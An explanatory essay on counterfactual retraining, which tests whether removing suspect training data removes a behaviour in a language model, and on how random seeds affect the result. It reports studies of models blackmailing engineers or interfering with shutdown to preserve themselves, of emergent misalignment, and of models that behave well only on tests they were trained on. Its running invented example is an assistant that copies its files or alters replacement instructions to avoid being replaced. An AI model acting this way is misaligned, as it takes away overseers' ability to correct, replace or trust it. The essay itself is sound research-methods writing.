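# Retraining a model without the data suspected of giving it a goal, and what random seeds do to the answer

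## What does it mean to say that training data gave a model a goal?

Counterfactual retraining is an experiment that tests which part of a language model's training data caused a behavior. Researchers remove or alter the data they suspect, train again with everything else as close as possible to the original run, and compare the new model with the old one. In terms of this experiment, the otherwise vague claim that certain documents gave a model a goal means that without those documents the model would not have had the goal, or would have been less likely to have it.

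A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text, most of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it the same way on example conversations, so that it learns to answer as an assistant would. The next stage is preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses, or reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own responses and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

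These stages differ greatly in size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better material, a stage they call midtraining. Fine-tuning used 2.15 million conversations, and preference training used 270,000 pairs of responses. The data responsible for an unwanted behaviour could be in any of these stages.

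Training also involves chance. The weights start at random values and the examples come in a random order, both derived from a number called the seed. A different seed gives a different model from the same data. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the seed mainly determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any weights the developers add.

Much of the evidence on how data produce unintended behaviour concerns emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In the standard case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained a security flaw and no comment on it. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the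 time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans. Models fine-tuned in much the same way on secure code did not behave like this, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it. Those controls are a small-scale form of counterfactual retraining, since the data changed and the behaviour went away. It is less clear whether a goal went away, because Betley and colleagues call the behaviour diffuse and "non-goal-directed".

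### Why the question is about data

Nobody can reliably switch off a goal in a language model and watch what changes, which would be the obvious way to test whether the goal causes a behaviour. A goal has no agreed location in the weights, and researchers infer it from what the model does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals" to such systems. They had a model steer through a grid towards a goal square and trained probes, small classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity, to recover what it represented. The probes recovered a coarse map with the rough positions of the agent and the goal, as well as some of the upcoming moves. The researchers knew what to look for and could check the answer because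 they had set the goal themselves, but they couldn't do the same for an unintended goal.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers turned internal features associated with an "evil" persona up or down while a model was running. Misalignment rose and fell with the features, though turning them down did not eliminate it. Even complete control of the behaviour through these features would show only what produces it in the finished model, not where it came from.

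Researchers frame the causal question in terms of data because data are easier to handle. Anyone who has the training set can delete a document from it and know exactly what they deleted.

Reading the suspect data may not reveal what it would do to a model, although it would take much less compute than retraining. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for small fine-tuning sets that look ordinary but induce one of eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read 64 of these sets correctly predicted an induced behaviour in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. A frontier language model was correct in 86%. The search favoured surprising sets, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict. But when experts can barely predict an effect, someone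 has to train a model to establish it.

### The notation, and an invented example

Let D be the training dataset and S the suspect part of it. Let A be the training procedure, meaning the network's design, the learning rate, the sequence of stages and whatever else turns data into a model. Let u be the seed. Then A(D, u) is a trained model. The last letter, m, stands for the measurement, a rule that takes a trained model and returns one number. The original outcome is

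m(A(D, u))

and the experiment compares it with

m(A(D without S, u)).

The difference between the two is the effect of S on the measurement at that seed. This scheme is adapted from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which divides machine learning into choosing data, applying a learning algorithm and evaluating the result. *MAGIC* uses the letter S for the whole pool of possible examples. Writing the seed u separately makes it clear that an experimenter can either hold it at its original value to study one particular model, or vary it to study all the models the procedure might have produced. Betley, Tan and colleagues, who first reported emergent misalignment, varied the seed and pooled ten training runs on insecure code and six for each control.

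In an invented example, a company tests an assistant it has trained in simulated offices. In each test, the assistant comes across an email saying that a newer model will replace it on Friday, and it has the means to interfere. It interferes in 60 of 200 tests, either by copying its own files to another server or by altering the instructions for the switch. An engineer notices that the pretraining data contain 40,000 stories in which an AI fights its own shutdown, and suspects that they led to this behavior. Here D is everything the company trained on, S is the 40,000 stories, A is the company's training recipe and u is the seed of the original run.

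In fictional scenarios, models from several developers have blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the highest rate among its own models was 96%, for Claude Opus 4. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the model most likely learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained a base model (one fresh from pretraining) on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell. This is good evidence that stories can change the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the old stories caused it, because the experiment added new stories without removing the old ones. Tice and colleagues did remove text about AI before pretraining, and their model chose misaligned actions less often.

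### Choosing the measurement

The invented company needs a numerical measure of "resists replacement", and it has several ways to get one. Tice and colleagues used 4,174 written scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is in charge of designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. They asked every question in eight formats because the wording and the order of the options can affect the answer. Such a test needs few resources and works even on a model that has had no fine-tuning, but the option a model picks from a list may differ from what it would do if it had tools.

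An interactive test comes closer to measuring what a model does. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a set of 36 fixed scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. A second model converses with the tested one for up to eight turns, and a third scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. One transcript scored 8 for advocacy alone, without any refusal or deception. The company in the example might well want to distinguish an assistant that objects to its replacement from one that sabotages it. Suppose the company decides, before seeing any results, that only interference counts. Then m is the share of the 200 scenarios in which the assistant interferes, and for the original model m is 0.30.

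When a judge gives scores, someone also has to choose a cut-off for misalignment. Paulo and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 44 prompts, had a judge model rate them from 0 to 9, and counted everything below 3 as misaligned. They checked that slightly different cut-offs gave qualitatively the same results, which is sensible for any measurement of this sort. A single average can also mislead. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven across test questions, so a shift in m may come from a handful of scenarios. Keeping the results for each scenario alongside the total is therefore useful.

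### From the measurement to the goal

A goal, in the sense that matters here, is a latent disposition, a tendency to act in certain ways when the circumstances call for it. A model can have one without showing it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Suppose the company retrains without the stories and m drops from 0.30 to 0.01. The drop alone doesn't establish that the stories gave the original assistant a goal of staying in service, or that the new one lacks it. The new assistant might have the same tendency and not have shown it in these 200 scenarios.

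This happens with real models. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. When the model was also told to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes. That model answered harmlessly when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

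Dubiński and colleagues diluted the harmful data rather than deleting them, so their result does not carry over directly to a complete removal. But removal is rarely complete, and if the company's filter misses one story in twenty, the retraining data are also a diluted mix. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment when insecure code made up 5% of their mix.

Training aimed at the test can have the same effect. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, scored near zero on it but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. Arghal and colleagues also raise the possibility that a system with misaligned goals behaves well in a test because good behaviour serves those goals.

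Inferring a particular goal from resistance is no safer. The original assistant, the one that copied its files, might value its own continued operation, or it might be trying to finish its assigned work, which the replacement would interrupt. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests in which frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to complete a task, and cautions that a choice to keep running does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective. The assistant might also be playing a part. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude took the blackmail scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, misalignment was markedly higher when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Tice and colleagues designed the misaligned option in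 their written scenarios to be useful for a wide range of goals, so those scenarios cannot separate these explanations.

The behaviour may have no goal behind it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. They propose varying the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes as the supposed reason would predict, for instance by watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. The company could similarly let the assistant finish its task before the replacement arrives. If the interference stops, concern for the task explains it better than self-preservation does.

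Such variations rule out some descriptions of a model's goal, but more than one may remain. Smith and colleagues allow that the beliefs and goals of current language models may be underdetermined, with no fact about behaviour that would decide between rival descriptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical limits on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in new surroundings, even assuming that a model of the world guides its behaviour.

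If the company's result holds up, it shows that this training run produced an assistant that interfered in 30% of the scenarios when the data included the stories, and in 1% when it didn't. To go from this measured behaviour to the claim that the stories gave the assistant a goal, the company would also have to show that the original assistant interfered for the same reason across varied circumstances, and that the retrained one shows no sign of that reason in situations unlike the 200 already tested.

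## What is changed, and what is held fixed, when the model is retrained?

Before the company in the example can run A(D without S, u), it has to decide which documents belong to S, what to do with them, where training restarts and how long it lasts. Different decisions give different models, so the claim that the assistant would not have interfered without the stories has no definite meaning until the company has decided.

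### Which data are suspect

The company should fix the contents of S before it sees any retrained model. Otherwise it could try several versions and report whichever reduces the behaviour most. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open model that sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. They ranked its 378,341 preference pairs by three methods and, for each ranking, retrained the model without the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs. The original model gave a harmful response 7.6% of the time, and the nine retrained models did so between 2.9% and 5.8% of the time. They published all nine results. Reporting only the lowest would probably have overstated the effect.

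Defining S by source is the least ambiguous option. If the stories all came from one fiction archive, the company could drop the archive, but this would also remove its other fiction and might leave copies of the stories elsewhere in the training data.

A content filter searches the whole dataset. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. It caught general discussion of AI as well as negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. This S is far broader than stories about shutdown, so their experiment can't separate the effect of fiction from that of news or research papers. Filters also miss documents they should remove. *DETER* (2026), which is about keeping medical knowledge out of models, reports that 15% of medical documents would stay in the data at the threshold that best balances missed documents against wrongly removed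 ones.

A judge model can read and score each document. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary ones. The 6,000 conversations that their judge scored highest included 97.3% of the risky ones. But a judge's scores depend on what a text looks like, so it will do worse when harmful data look ordinary.

The last option is an attribution score, which estimates how much each example contributed to the behaviour. The prompts used to rank examples should differ from those used to measure the behaviour, or the choice of S may be tailored to the test. Xiao and Aranguri ranked examples with 150 prompts and measured the behaviour with a different 120.

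Suppose the company runs a keyword search, has a judge model read the results, checks a sample by hand, and then freezes the list at 40,000 stories.

### What happens to the suspect data

The company can do several things with the stories, and each asks something different about the assistant.

| Intervention | How would the assistant behave if... |
|---|---|
| Delete the stories | ...they had never been in the data? |
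| Replace each with neutral text of the same length | ...it had read something else in their place? |
| Set their loss weight to zero | ...they had kept their place in training but taught it nothing? |
| Mask only the passages where the AI resists | ...it had read those passages without learning to write them? |
| Rewrite them so that the AI accepts shutdown | ...it had read evidence for the opposite behaviour? |

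The loss is the number that training reduces, here a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Giving a story's loss a weight of zero is close to deleting the story, because the story no longer affects the updates. Every other document keeps its place in the order. The company still has to choose whether the other documents in the same batch (the group of examples used for one update) then count for slightly more.

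Masking part of a document is even less like deleting it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried two ways of masking medical text. They either let the model read the medical tokens as context without training it to predict them, or replaced the tokens with a special placeholder. They point out that a model may form useful representations of masked text it can still read, whereas placeholders make the surrounding text less coherent. If the company masked only the AI's acts of resistance, the assistant would still learn to predict the engineers' alarm on the next page, and could learn from it what AIs in stories do.

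Swapping the labels in a preference pair adds contrary evidence. In many of the pairs that Xiao and Aranguri ranked highest, the label favoured complying with a harmful request over refusing it. Deleting such a pair removes training towards compliance, while swapping its labels also adds training towards refusal. A fall in the behaviour after a swap therefore doesn't show how the model would have behaved without the pair. Swapping also isn't reliably more effective than deletion. With the top 30,000 pairs from their own ranking method, swapping brought the harmful rate down to 1.7% and deletion to 2.9%, but with the top 12,000, the rate was 6.3% after swapping and 3.3% after deletion.

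Since the company wants to know where the behaviour came from, deletion fits its question best.

### Where training restarts

Training from scratch is the only way to remove the stories from every stage, and it takes about as much computing as the original run. Tice and colleagues used roughly 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train each model. If the suspect data came late in training, the company can restart from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before that data entered, because removing it would not have changed anything earlier. Xiao and Aranguri could do this because the pairs they suspected were all in the final preference training.

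Retraining from a late checkpoint can give misleading results if earlier training included similar data. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a midtrained checkpoint of OLMo 3 and tried to remove habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most habits, deleting the top-ranked tenth of the fine-tuning data worked no better than deleting a random tenth. They suspect that the model already had the habits and fine-tuning only brought them out, because midtraining had included some of the same source conversations as the fine-tuning data. When they started from a checkpoint before midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better for the two habits they retested. A failed removal after a late restart therefore shows only that the late data wasn't needed to produce the habit, given the model's earlier training.

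The effect of training data also depends on when in training it appears. Tice and colleagues added invented documents about AI behaviour either throughout training or only near the end. In models without post-training, the late additions changed behaviour more than those spread throughout. Removing stories from the last stage alone is therefore a poor substitute for removing them from every stage.

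Wherever the company restarts training, it has to repeat every later stage. In reinforcement learning, the retrained model will give different responses and so produce different training data. The company should let that happen, because the stories may have had part of their effect by changing the responses the original model was trained on. Reusing the responses recorded in the original run could teach the retrained model the behaviour the company is trying to trace.

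A short trial can help before a full run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes tests that continue pretraining for 100 steps on about 210 million tokens, of which the experimenters altered around 1%. Effects were significant even when only 0.1% of the tokens were altered, and they grew with that share, though altering too many tokens may make training unstable. Such a trial shows the effect of seeing some data late in training, so it can't replace the full experiment.

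### How long training lasts

Deleting data leaves the company with less to train on. It can train for fewer steps, or keep the number of steps and repeat some of the remaining data. *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) keeps the steps constant when comparing training sets of different sizes, so a larger set adds distinct data without adding optimisation. Tice and colleagues did something similar. Their filter left 453.5 billion tokens of pretraining data, and they repeated some of these to get back to 500 billion. As a result, the filtered model saw some ordinary documents more often than the original did.

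At that scale the repetition is probably harmless, since earlier work found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text. Repetition is a bigger problem in fine-tuning. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, fine-tuned a model on 11,250 conversations about code, 10,000 of which contained invented private details. They masked the details and kept the conversations. If they had deleted all 10,000 conversations and trained for the same number of steps, the model would have seen each remaining conversation nine times as often.

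The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, usually falls towards the end of training on a schedule. If the company stopped training early and left the schedule unchanged, the new model would miss the final, smallest updates. The company should either stretch or shrink the schedule to fit the new run, or keep the run and the schedule at their original length.

None of this makes much difference for the 40,000 stories, because at 2,000 tokens each they total 80 million tokens, or 0.016% of a 500-billion-token dataset. The company replaces them with repeats of other documents and keeps the schedule unchanged.

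### Controls for the effect of deletion itself

A behaviour can become rarer just because the model trained on less data. The company can test for this with a random-removal control, a run in which it deletes random documents containing the same total number of tokens and changes nothing else. The relevant comparison is then between the model trained without the stories and the model trained without the random documents.

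This control can change the conclusion. In another experiment, Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with stylistic quirks, such as needless parentheses. The quirks appeared in 24% of test tasks after ordinary training, and in 1.3% when the researchers masked the stretches of code to which a reference model assigned low probability. Masking the same number of random tokens reduced this to 8.5%, so most of the fall did not depend on choosing the right tokens. In the experiment with private details, random masking didn't help at all.

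The control is weaker when S is a large part of the data, because a random deletion then removes much of S too. Rosser and Lee's mixture of risky and ordinary conversations produced misaligned answers 18.7% of the time, and deleting a random half reduced this to 13.9%. But the deleted half included 3,019 of the 6,000 risky conversations, so the fall was not due to the smaller dataset alone. Deleting random documents only from outside S avoids the problem.

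An experiment that swaps preference labels needs a control that swaps labels at random. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiments, deleting 30,000 random pairs lowered the harmful rate from 7.6% to 6.7%, while swapping the labels on 30,000 random pairs lowered it to 5.0%.

The company's stories are also fiction, and random web pages mostly aren't, so the random-removal control would not show whether losing 80 million tokens of any fiction makes the assistant less inclined to act out dramatic scenes. A second control run, trained without 40,000 stories on other subjects, would test for this.

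The company also has to check that the retrained assistant is as capable as the original, because a model can lose a behaviour through bad training rather than through the removal of data. One of Rosser and Lee's removals seemed to make a model refer less to ethical frameworks, but that run had largely failed to turn the midtrained model into an assistant, and the result scored like the midtrained model on every other behaviour too. Tice and colleagues compared their models on seven standard tests of ability, and the filtered model averaged 0.48 against 0.49 for the unfiltered one. General tests may not be enough, since interfering with a replacement requires finding an email, understanding it and using tools. The company should also give both assistants ordinary office tasks that need those skills.

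### Leaving out a whole stage

Before paying for a full retraining run, the company might want to know which stage of training to look at. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, call this problem accountability attribution. For each stage, they ask how the final model would have behaved if that stage's updates had never happened and the later stages had gone ahead. The effect of the stage is

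m(final model) − m(final model with the stage skipped).

Their method estimates the second term without retraining. Each update changes the weights and the momentum, a running record of recent updates that influences the next one. Call this change w for update t. A matrix M for each later step approximates how a small difference before that step turns into a difference after it, given the learning rate, the momentum, the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and the curvature of the loss. If training has K steps, numbered from 0, multiplying by the matrices in turn carries the change forward to the end:

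E(t) = M(K−1) ... M(t+1) w(t).

The last step is to multiply the part of E(t) that concerns the weights by the gradient of m, which is the rate at which the measurement changes with each weight of the final model. Adding the results for all the updates in a stage gives that stage's estimated effect.

This is a linear approximation, and it gets worse as the real and imagined training runs diverge. Zhang, Du and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the stage's immediate changes, and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. The method is therefore most reliable for short stages late in training, and least reliable for pretraining, the stage the company suspects.

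In their main test, Zhang, Du and colleagues trained classifiers in three stages on different data, then retrained them, skipping one stage at a time, and compared the real effects with the estimates. The correlations for the first, second and third stages were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for a language model classifying toxic comments, and 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for a network classifying photographs of faces. Because these correlations are across test examples, they show that the method can identify which examples a stage affected most, but not that it gets the size of the effect right. Zhang, Du and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for large models.

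Skipping a stage also removes much more than the suspect data. An assistant that skipped fine-tuning might leave its replacement alone just because it could hardly follow instructions. If the stories are scattered throughout pretraining, skipping a stage can't remove them without removing a lot of other data.

### Two designs for the same suspicion

Suppose that 4,000 of the 40,000 stories also went into midtraining because a quality filter rated them highly. In its first design, worked out above, the company deletes every copy of the stories, trains from scratch with the original seed and the same number of steps, and repeats all the later stages. The new assistant interferes in 1% of the scenarios, compared with 29% for the assistant from the random-removal control. Both do ordinary office work as well as the original.

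A colleague proposes a second design that needs a fraction of the compute. It restarts training from the end of pretraining, removes only the 4,000 midtraining copies, and replaces them with other midtraining text. The random-removal control starts from the same point. The assistant trained without the 4,000 copies interferes in 27% of the scenarios, only slightly less than the original's 30%.

These results don't conflict. The first design tests whether the assistant would have interfered if it had never read the stories, and the second tests whether it would have interfered if it had read them only in pretraining. Someone who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the stories weren't to blame. The second result is still useful in practice, because these figures indicate that the company could not fix the assistant by removing the stories from the midtraining data alone and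 keeping the pretrained model it has already paid for.

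## Is the counterfactual one model or many?

Researchers often write about "the" retrained model, as though the data alone determined the result. *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the effect of a training example by comparison with the model retrained without it, and the definition doesn't mention seeds. But training on the same data with a different seed gives a different model. The company retrained its assistant without the stories using the original seed, and the new assistant interfered in 1% of the scenarios. Another seed might have given 0%, or 25%. So the company could mean either of two things when it asks how its assistant would have behaved without the stories.

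### This assistant, or any the company might have trained

The single-model counterfactual is what this particular model would have been if it had been trained on different data with the same random choices. Ilyas and Engstrom proposed that attribution methods should predict it. Earlier methods could only predict how a training algorithm would behave on average if the data changed, but people often want to know how a training example affected the model they have. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that the same data always give the same model and any change in the measurement comes from the change in the data.

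The distributional counterfactual is the distribution of models that results from training on the altered data with different random seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset, so retraining on identical data is another draw. On this view, the effect of the stories is how removing them changes the distribution, and the original assistant is one sample from the distribution with the stories included.

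Which of these the company should want depends on how it will use the answer. If the assistant has sabotaged a customer's server and the company has to explain why, the explanation has to be about that assistant, not the others the company might have trained. If the company is instead deciding whether to filter such stories out of the data for its next model, the original seed hardly matters, because the next model will have different random choices. The general claim that stories about AIs fighting shutdown make assistants resist replacement is also about the distribution, so a result from one seed isn't enough to support it.

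### The same distinction in causal theory

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, represents a system by a set of equations together with background conditions, U, which the equations don't explain. Once U has a particular value u, the equations determine everything else. Pearl writes

Y_x(u) = y

for the statement that Y would have been y, had X been x, in situation u. If u varies from case to case, the statement has a probability, P(Y_x = y), which is the share of cases in which Y would be y if someone set X to x. In a retraining experiment, X is the dataset, u is the seed and Y is the measurement. The single-model counterfactual is Y_x(u) for the original seed, and the distributional one is P(Y_x = y) over all seeds.

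Medical researchers can usually learn only what share of patients recover with a drug and what share recover without it. A randomised trial doesn't show how many of those who recovered with the drug would have stayed ill without it because, as Pearl points out, nobody can test the same patient both with and without treatment. A company can train the same model both with and without the suspect data, provided it recorded the seed and can reproduce the run.

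This matters because the two distributions don't determine what would have happened to a particular model. Suppose the company trains 100 assistants with the stories and 100 without them, using the same 100 seeds for both groups, and counts as a resister any assistant that interferes in more than 10% of the scenarios. With the stories, 40 of the assistants are resisters, and without them, 20 are. If the 20 seeds that give resisters without the stories are all among the original 40, removing the stories prevents resistance for half of the 40. If they are all among the other 60, removing the stories prevents resistance for all of the original 40 and creates it for 20 others. The totals are the same, but the chance that a given resister would have been harmless without the stories is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second.

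Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a method can perfectly predict the average over seeds and still fail on individual models. Perfect predictions for each model are enough to give the average, since one can average them over seeds.

If the company had lost the original seed, it could still reason about this assistant, though less precisely. Pearl's procedure for such cases has three steps: use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the background conditions, set X to its hypothetical value, and work out Y. Because the original assistant was a resister, the company could narrow the seed to 40 of the 100. It could then say how many of those 40 seeds give harmless assistants without the stories, but not whether its own assistant's seed is one of them.

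### How much of the outcome is chance

Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any prediction into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from the randomness of training. Let f be the measurement on a model trained on some dataset, which varies with the seed. Let p be a prediction made from the dataset alone, and let E stand for the average over seeds. Then

E[(p − f)²] = (p − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

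The first term is the reducible error, which is zero when the prediction equals the true average. The second is the irreducible error, which is the variance of f over seeds and does not depend on the prediction.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, let f be 1 if the assistant is a resister and 0 if it isn't. Without the stories, 20 of the 100 assistants were resisters, so take the probability to be 0.2. The irreducible error is then

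0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16.

A prediction of 0.2 has no reducible error, but its average squared error is still 0.16. A prediction of 0, meaning that the assistant will certainly be harmless, adds a reducible error of 0.04, for a total of 0.20. A prediction of 0.5 adds 0.09, for a total of 0.25.

An average squared error of 0.16 corresponds to a typical error of 0.4, which is large for an outcome that can only be 0 or 1. So even someone who knew the probability exactly could not predict a single run well. The irreducible part of the error shrinks as more seeds give the same result. If only 1% of seeds gave resisters, it would be about 0.01, and the single-model and distributional answers would nearly always agree. The choice between them matters most when the behaviour is neither rare nor nearly universal among seeds.

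With the seed fixed, f is a single number and the irreducible error is zero, but prediction is no easier because the method must now predict every effect of that seed's random choices.

Ilyas and Engstrom describe the irreducible error as fundamentally unattributable to data. This is true of where one run falls within the distribution, but the distribution's width may itself depend on the data, and a comparison of averages would miss that.

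### Effects that leave the average unchanged

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the distributional influence of a training example as the difference between a measurement's distribution when the example is in the data and its distribution when the example is left out. The definition also applies to a group of examples, such as the stories. The definition doesn't specify how to measure the difference, but they suggest three ways. Let X be the measurement with the full data and Y the measurement after the removal, each varying over seeds.

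Two of their versions compare the means and the variances. The third uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If both sides have the same number of runs, one can compute it by sorting both lists of measurements and pairing their values in order, from lowest to highest. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference within the pairs.

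Suppose that when models are trained with the stories, half the seeds produce assistants that never interfere and half produce assistants that always interfere. Suppose also that when models are trained without the stories, every seed produces an assistant that interferes in 50% of the scenarios.

| Version | Formula | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean influence | E(X) − E(Y) | 0 |
| Variance increase influence | Var(Y) − Var(X) | −0.25 |
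| Wasserstein influence | W₂(X, Y) | 0.5 |

With the stories in the data, the company could train a few assistants, test them and keep a harmless one, but after the stories were removed, none of the assistants would be harmless. Someone who compared only the averages would miss this difference and conclude that the stories had no effect.

The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the means, so it also detects shifts in the mean. But it has no sign. A value of 0.5 could mean that the behaviour became more common or less common, so the company would have to report the means as well.

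Mlodozeniec and colleagues show the same thing in small networks. They first trained networks on an artificial regression problem, predicting one number from another. Removing one training point, x30, moved the average prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other. But the most influential point by the Wasserstein measure was x31. Removing it moved the average only modestly but made networks with different seeds disagree much more. In a second demonstration, they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and predicted which images they could remove to reduce the variance of a measurement while changing its mean very little. When they retrained without those images, the distribution changed as predicted.

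To test how often the versions agree, they also removed a random tenth of the training data in 20 different ways, retrained with 50 seeds each time, and ranked the removals by each version of influence. The rankings by mean and by variance shared 11% of their top tenth for the digits and 8% for a network that predicts the strength of concrete. Unrelated rankings would share 10% on average, so a removal's effect on the mean was almost no guide to whether its effect on the variance would be among the largest. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because 50 seeds give only a rough estimate of a variance. The rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance shared about half of their top tenth. The experiments show that data can affect the spread, but all of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the results don't show how often this happens at scale.

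### What "the same seed" means after a deletion

Retraining with the same seed doesn't guarantee a single-model counterfactual. The training program uses the seed to shuffle the list of documents, and removing documents shortens the list, so the same seed gives a different shuffle.

Shuffling first and deleting afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each batch holds four documents, so the first contains documents 1 to 4 and the second 5 to 8. If the company deletes document 2, document 5 moves into the first batch, document 9 moves into the second, and every later batch changes too. The new run then groups all its data differently from the old one, in addition to missing a document. In pretraining, developers usually join documents end to end and cut them into rows of equal length, so deleting even one paragraph would shift everything after it.

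An experimenter can keep the rest of the training data in place by setting the suspect documents' loss weight to zero, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, or by replacing each one with text of the same length in the same position. The company planned to replace its stories with repeats of other documents, which would work if each repeat took up exactly the same space as the story it replaced.

The computer also has to behave identically in both runs. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run, and because each addition involves rounding, the totals can differ in their last digits. Training can amplify these differences over thousands of steps. An experimenter has to make the software use a fixed order of operations, then check that two runs on the same data produce identical weights.

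Reinforcement learning is harder to match because each assistant trains on its own responses. The company can reuse the random numbers that select each token, but once the two assistants give tokens different probabilities, the same numbers can select different tokens. Once they do, the two runs train on different data.

The distributional counterfactual doesn't require this precision. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed single examples from the concrete data and chose the seeds for the original and retrained networks independently. The effects were tiny compared with the variation between seeds. But when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the average measurements they had predicted had a correlation of nearly 90% with those they found after retraining.

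### One row of text, replaced in 24 runs

Few experiments have run a strictly matched counterfactual through all of pretraining. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did so with the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained 32 of these models from scratch, each on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds and four conditions. Each run took 9,536 steps, with a batch of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens per step.

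At step 200, when the learning rate first reached its peak, they replaced one row of the batch in 24 of the runs. The new row contained a 194-token passage surrounded by text that was always the same. One version of the passage was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964. Another was a similar account of an invented pianist, Gizmo Harrington. They matched these two so that each changed the whole batch's gradient by almost exactly the same amount. The third version was random keyboard characters. The remaining eight runs, one for each seed, kept their original row and served as controls for the runs that shared their seed.

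Speck and Shepard checked the matching by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights at step 199. The four runs with the same seed had identical fingerprints, even on two different machines, and each of the eight seeds produced a different fingerprint. Each model and its twin were therefore identical up to that step.

The models learned the passages from a single exposure. Fifty steps later, the model that had seen the Harrington passage predicted it better than the model that had seen the Nicol passage instead, with a loss 0.039 nats per token lower (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On the Nicol passage, the model that had seen it had the lower loss by 0.044 nats per token. At all eight seeds, each passage was predicted better by the model that had seen it.

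By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference. With eight seeds, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.025 nats for the Harrington passage and 0.079 nats for the Nicol passage. They would therefore probably have detected the Harrington effect if it had stayed at its earlier size, but they could have missed the Nicol effect even if it had persisted in full.

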